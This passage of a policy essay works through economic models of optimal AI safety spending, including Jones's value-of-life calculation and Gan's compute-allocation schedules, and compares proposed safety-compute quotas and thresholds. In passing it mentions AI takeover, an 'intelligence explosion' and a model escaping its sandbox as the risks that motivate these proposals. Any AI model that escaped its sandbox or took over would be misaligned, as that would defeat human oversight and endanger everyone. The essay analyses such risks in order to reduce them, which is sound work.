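- δ is the chance that AI kills everyone;
- V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption.

US agencies value a life at about $10 million, and the average American consumes $56,000 a year, so V is about 180. Jones combines this with a 1 percent risk and a cautious guess of 0.01 for η. The right side is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8 percent of their income.

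The full model gives a much larger share. In its baseline, the risk is 1 percent and arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones finds that the country should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. This share is higher than the earlier 1.8 percent mainly because η is 0.275 instead of 0.01.

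| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5 percent | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four fifths of it | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| People also value one future generation as large as today's | 29.5% |

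The justified budget is smaller than in the baseline case if research is very effective, because less money is enough, or if it is ineffective, because the money achieves little.

Jones then drew 10 million random combinations of the inputs. The best share averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, where the risk was very small or spending hardly reduced it.

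But these percentages look too high for a 1 percent risk. In the baseline, an American with an average income of $85,000 would pay about $134,000 over ten years to lower the risk by 0.33 percentage points. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $33,000. The March 2025 draft seems to compare ten years of spending with a single year's consumption, which understates the cost of safety by a factor of ten. If the full cost were counted, the baseline would justify no spending on a 1 percent risk, and the risk would have to be 10 percent to justify spending 15.8 percent of GDP.

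There is still a case for large spending after this correction if the risk is as high as many researchers think. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, optimal spending in the corrected model would still be 8.3 percent of GDP.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of its consumption every year, forever, even if the risk from AI is near the bottom of the experts' range. But their calculation assumes that the payment removes the danger completely, so it gives the most that safety could be worth rather than the amount a real research program should receive.

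None of these figures is a share of a developer's budget. One percent of US GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, about seven times what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure at its third-quarter rate. A government that accepted even a small part of Jones's estimate would run out of trained researchers and good projects long before it had spent all the money the estimate justified. Jones ends by asking whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. Such a tax would take money from both capability research and customers, so there would be no need to choose between them.

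### What does a given sacrifice buy?

If customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of their services, Gan's early schedule of safety research lowers the assumed chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent.

The 75 percent is an assumption, so Gan repeats the calculation with lower probabilities. The same early schedule lowers a 25 percent chance to 14 percent, a 10 percent chance to 5.3 percent and a 5 percent chance to 2.6 percent. It removes about half of the total hazard each time. The fall from 75 percent is proportionally smaller because halving the hazard doesn't halve a probability that high.

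Cutting capability research as well gains less than one point at this limit, but the next table shows that it gains more when customers can lose more. The range in the table's last column depends on how many of the chips freed from capability research after the endpoint could serve customers. The lower figure applies if none could.

| Services customers lose | Constant safety share | Chance of catastrophe, constant share | Chance, early schedule | Chance, early schedule that may also cut capability research |
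|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 11.5% | 15% | 57.7% | 51.0% | 50.1 to 51.0% |
| 34.5% | 31% | 40.9% | 36.0% | 28.2 to 33.9% |
| 69.1% | 46% | 31.2% | 30.0% | 14.5 to 21.1% |

At the highest limit, cutting capability research lowers the chance by another 9 to 15.5 points. The cut can also help at the 11.5 percent limit if capability research starts with a large share of compute or if extra service quickly loses its value to customers. In the second case, it lowers the chance by 13.1 points if customers can't use the freed chips.

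The third column shows diminishing returns. Up to the first limit, safety rises 1.5 points for each 1 percent of services lost. The gain per 1 percent falls to 0.7 points between the first and second limits, and to 0.3 between the second and third.

Gan doesn't say where to stop, but Jones's value of life allows a rough estimate. If the catastrophe killed everyone, removing 0.28 percentage points of risk (the unrounded figure for the last step) would be worth $28,000 to each American. The one percent of AI services given up over 18 months would be worth about $1,300 per person, even if AI services were as valuable as the entire US economy. The sacrifice is therefore still worthwhile when safety research uses nearly half of all compute. If the chance of catastrophe were 5 percent instead of 75 percent, the last step would be worth about $1,600 per person, close to break-even.

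So if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, almost any plausible level of risk justifies a share far above today's. The 51 percent would be 58 percent with the lower productivity value Gan tests, and 43 percent with the higher one.

Two other assumptions, how long the transition lasts and whether the danger ends with it, affect the level of risk even more. If the transition takes 36 months instead of 18, researchers have twice as long to learn, and the early schedule lowers the chance of catastrophe to 25 percent. But no reasonable safety share makes up for a danger that continues indefinitely after the endpoint. In one of Gan's test cases with such a danger, a constant 15 percent share leaves the chance of catastrophe above 99 percent.

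### Comparing the proposed percentages

Proposals use different totals, and some limit capability research without requiring any safety research.

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan cites this proposal, the oldest of the four main ones. Ethical use is a broader goal than understanding security problems. A company could meet part of the target by checking whether its models treat job applicants fairly, which is worth doing but doesn't show how a model might escape its sandbox.

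In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues proposed minimums of 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, but only as examples. These minimums were the second of four options. The first and simplest was a temporary pause in improving frontier models, which a government could enforce by making developers use all their compute for customers. The third would restrict companies' AI research to using models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. The fourth would limit risk directly, for instance to a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month.

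In November, Dean and Larsen suggested capping capability compute at 15 percent from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by a year. Gan's equations imply that a developer that cut capability research from 66 to 15 percent of its compute would reach the endpoint about nine months late. Dean and Larsen think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use it to agree on something more durable.

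In a forum post, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) proposes that developers give 25 percent of their compute to safety by the time their models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a capability score that combines many benchmarks. The share would rise further as capabilities increased.

The table applies each proposal to a developer with 100 units of compute, of which 55 go to research, as in Gan's starting split.

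| Proposal | Safety research gets at least | Capability research gets at most |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues: a third of research budgets | 18 units, including ethical use | 37 units |
| Lifland and colleagues: 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | 25 units | 5 units |
| Dean and Larsen: a 15% cap on capability research | No minimum | 15 units |
| ptd: 25% for safety at a score of 205 | 25 units, once models reach the score | 75 units |

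The first proposal requires less safety research than the second because it sets aside a third of a smaller total, even though it sounds the most demanding. If research used 73 units instead of 55, a third would be 24 units.

The third proposal provides more time, and the first and fourth produce knowledge. Only the August proposal requires both a large safety budget and a deep cut in capability research.

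None of these percentages comes from comparing what the last unit of budget achieves in each use. The fourth, 25 percent, has the most explicit derivation, so its weaknesses are easy to see. ptd says that 20 to 30 percent of nuclear plants' capital costs often goes to safety, and 25 percent is the midpoint of that range. Most of that money presumably pays for concrete, pumps and backup systems, so it resembles an AI developer's spending on monitoring and classifiers more than its spending on research.

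ptd derives the score of 205 by comparing two disasters. ptd puts the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion and the damage from the worst AI attack so far at $3 billion to $6 billion, at a time when the best public model scored 169. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every five points, so closing the gap takes about seven doublings, or 36 points, which brings the score to 205. ptd calls this assumption heavily simplified. ptd also calls the 25 percent share "obviously, not enough", but hopes companies might accept it.

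The trigger may also come too late. The post cites an estimate that AI will beat top experts at 210 points, only five points above the trigger. Suppose AI reaches 205 three months before the endpoint in Gan's model, and the developer then raises safety from 5 to 25 percent of compute, taking the extra compute from customers. The extra knowledge would make the final model about 15 percent less dangerous. Giving safety 25 percent from the beginning would make it 62 percent less dangerous.

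### Waiting for evidence of danger

IFP does not propose a percentage yet. Under its proposal, a developer would move resources out of risky automated research only after crossing a threshold set in advance. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would prepare guidelines, including how to divide resources between capability research and work on monitoring, control and alignment. The guidelines would also cover how to keep the companies commercially viable during the shift.

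An advantage of a threshold over a quota is that people who expect AI research to automate itself soon and people who doubt it can agree on one today, because the doubters expect never to reach it. If the doubters are right, the policy has very little downside. IFP wants the same to be true of any near-term measure, and also wants such measures to avoid slowing the spread of existing AI or penalizing careful companies.

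Safety research takes time. If researchers need a year to understand a problem, a threshold that developers cross six months before the danger arrives doesn't give them enough time. IFP itself asks how long policymakers would have to make decisions if capabilities keep growing exponentially. Some of its other recommendations partly address this problem because they would start now. For example, it wants at least $84 million a year for CAISI, which could then pay for extra compute for developers' alignment teams. But that is less than a quarter of what Anthropic's safety compute probably costs in three months, and a developer could offset the subsidy like any other grant.

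Anthropic's chief executive also puts more weight on how developers behave than on a set percentage. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that developers should slow down to give risk prevention time to keep up. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the chance of an AI disaster isn't fixed and depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can look inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. If he is right, a developer that meets its safety spending quota with poor research could be more dangerous than a careful one that spends half as much.

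In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) quotes Amodei's main proposals. Developers would assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to outside testing and let independent evaluators work inside the company. The government could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help improve future models. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

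Lifland supports most of this but thinks it would buy too little time. The AI Futures Project's model gives these median delays before AI can do nearly all white-collar work:

| Measure | Delay |
|---|---|
| A waiting period of 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months |
| The 14-day waiting period Anthropic is trying, if it lasted throughout the transition | 4 weeks |

Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had put off a large training run by six weeks while the rest of its research continued (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher. Researchers can use the six weeks to find better methods for the run.

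Amodei would answer that time alone doesn't make AI safe, and that close inspection can find problems a quota would miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland objects more specifically that nobody can yet assess these risks well enough to avoid contested decisions. A percentage of compute is a crude measure of safety, but a regulator can enforce it before anyone can assess the risks that well.

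### The case against any quota

Amodei wants to slow down AI development, but he also believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, which is one of the best reasons not to slow down. His own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent half of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to 30 million more deaths.

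In a world of 8 billion people, a year's delay saves more lives on average than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. A smaller reduction would be enough if future generations also counted. Economists disagree about how much risk AI's benefits can justify. In an earlier paper, Jones found that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI helps people live longer. Growiec and Prettner find that even if AI raised economic growth to 30 percent a year, society should build it only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28 percent.

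The objection applies mainly to caps on capability research, since safety research that uses customers' compute delays no new model.

A quota can waste money because it makes developers spend it whether or not they have good projects. They may relabel existing work, bid up the pay of the same few researchers, or run experiments nobody needs. The best budget was zero in a third of Jones's simulations, so any minimum would waste money in those cases.

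But nobody knows in advance which case is true, and the possible losses are very unequal. If safety research turned out to be useless, a 15 percent share would leave customers with 11.5 percent less AI service for 18 months. If it worked as Gan assumes, the same share would lower even a 5 percent chance of catastrophe to 3.1 percent. At Jones's value of life, that share is worthwhile if the research has a one in twelve chance of working. A minimum could also start low and rise over a year, and a developer with too few projects could meet it by giving chip time to outside researchers, which would reduce the waste but not eliminate it.

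A national quota binds only the companies in that country. IFP warns that rules enforced only in the United States could put American developers behind Chinese ones. Gan's model uses the AI Futures Project's judgment that a rival needs about a year to catch up. The 15 percent cap would cause a delay of about a year, so it could erase the whole lead.

Lifland and colleagues reply that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less advanced models to learn from and fewer good methods to steal. That helps only while Chinese companies depend on copying. Lifland accepts that the American lead is far shorter than the many years of slowdown he thinks are necessary, so he wants an international agreement.

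A safety minimum puts much less of the lead at risk. Gan's early schedule causes no delay if customers provide the compute, and a delay of at most about two weeks if capability research contributes at the 11.5 percent limit.

A quota could be prone to regulatory capture, because the companies it is supposed to restrain know the most about compute accounting and would probably help write its definitions. Keeping detailed records also costs a small company more in proportion to its size. IFP wants to avoid any new regulator that could concentrate power in a few companies, and Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture.

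A quota can exempt smaller companies, as SB 27 does, and it leaves officials less to decide than the alternatives do. Lifland and colleagues would ideally limit risk rather than compute, but they think a risk limit is more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government because risk assessments are so subjective. For the same reason, someone who fears capture should prefer a published percentage to a power to block individual models, even if that power came with the well-defined process Amodei wants.

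Companies can still lobby over the percentage, and SB 27's quarterly reviews would give them four chances a year.
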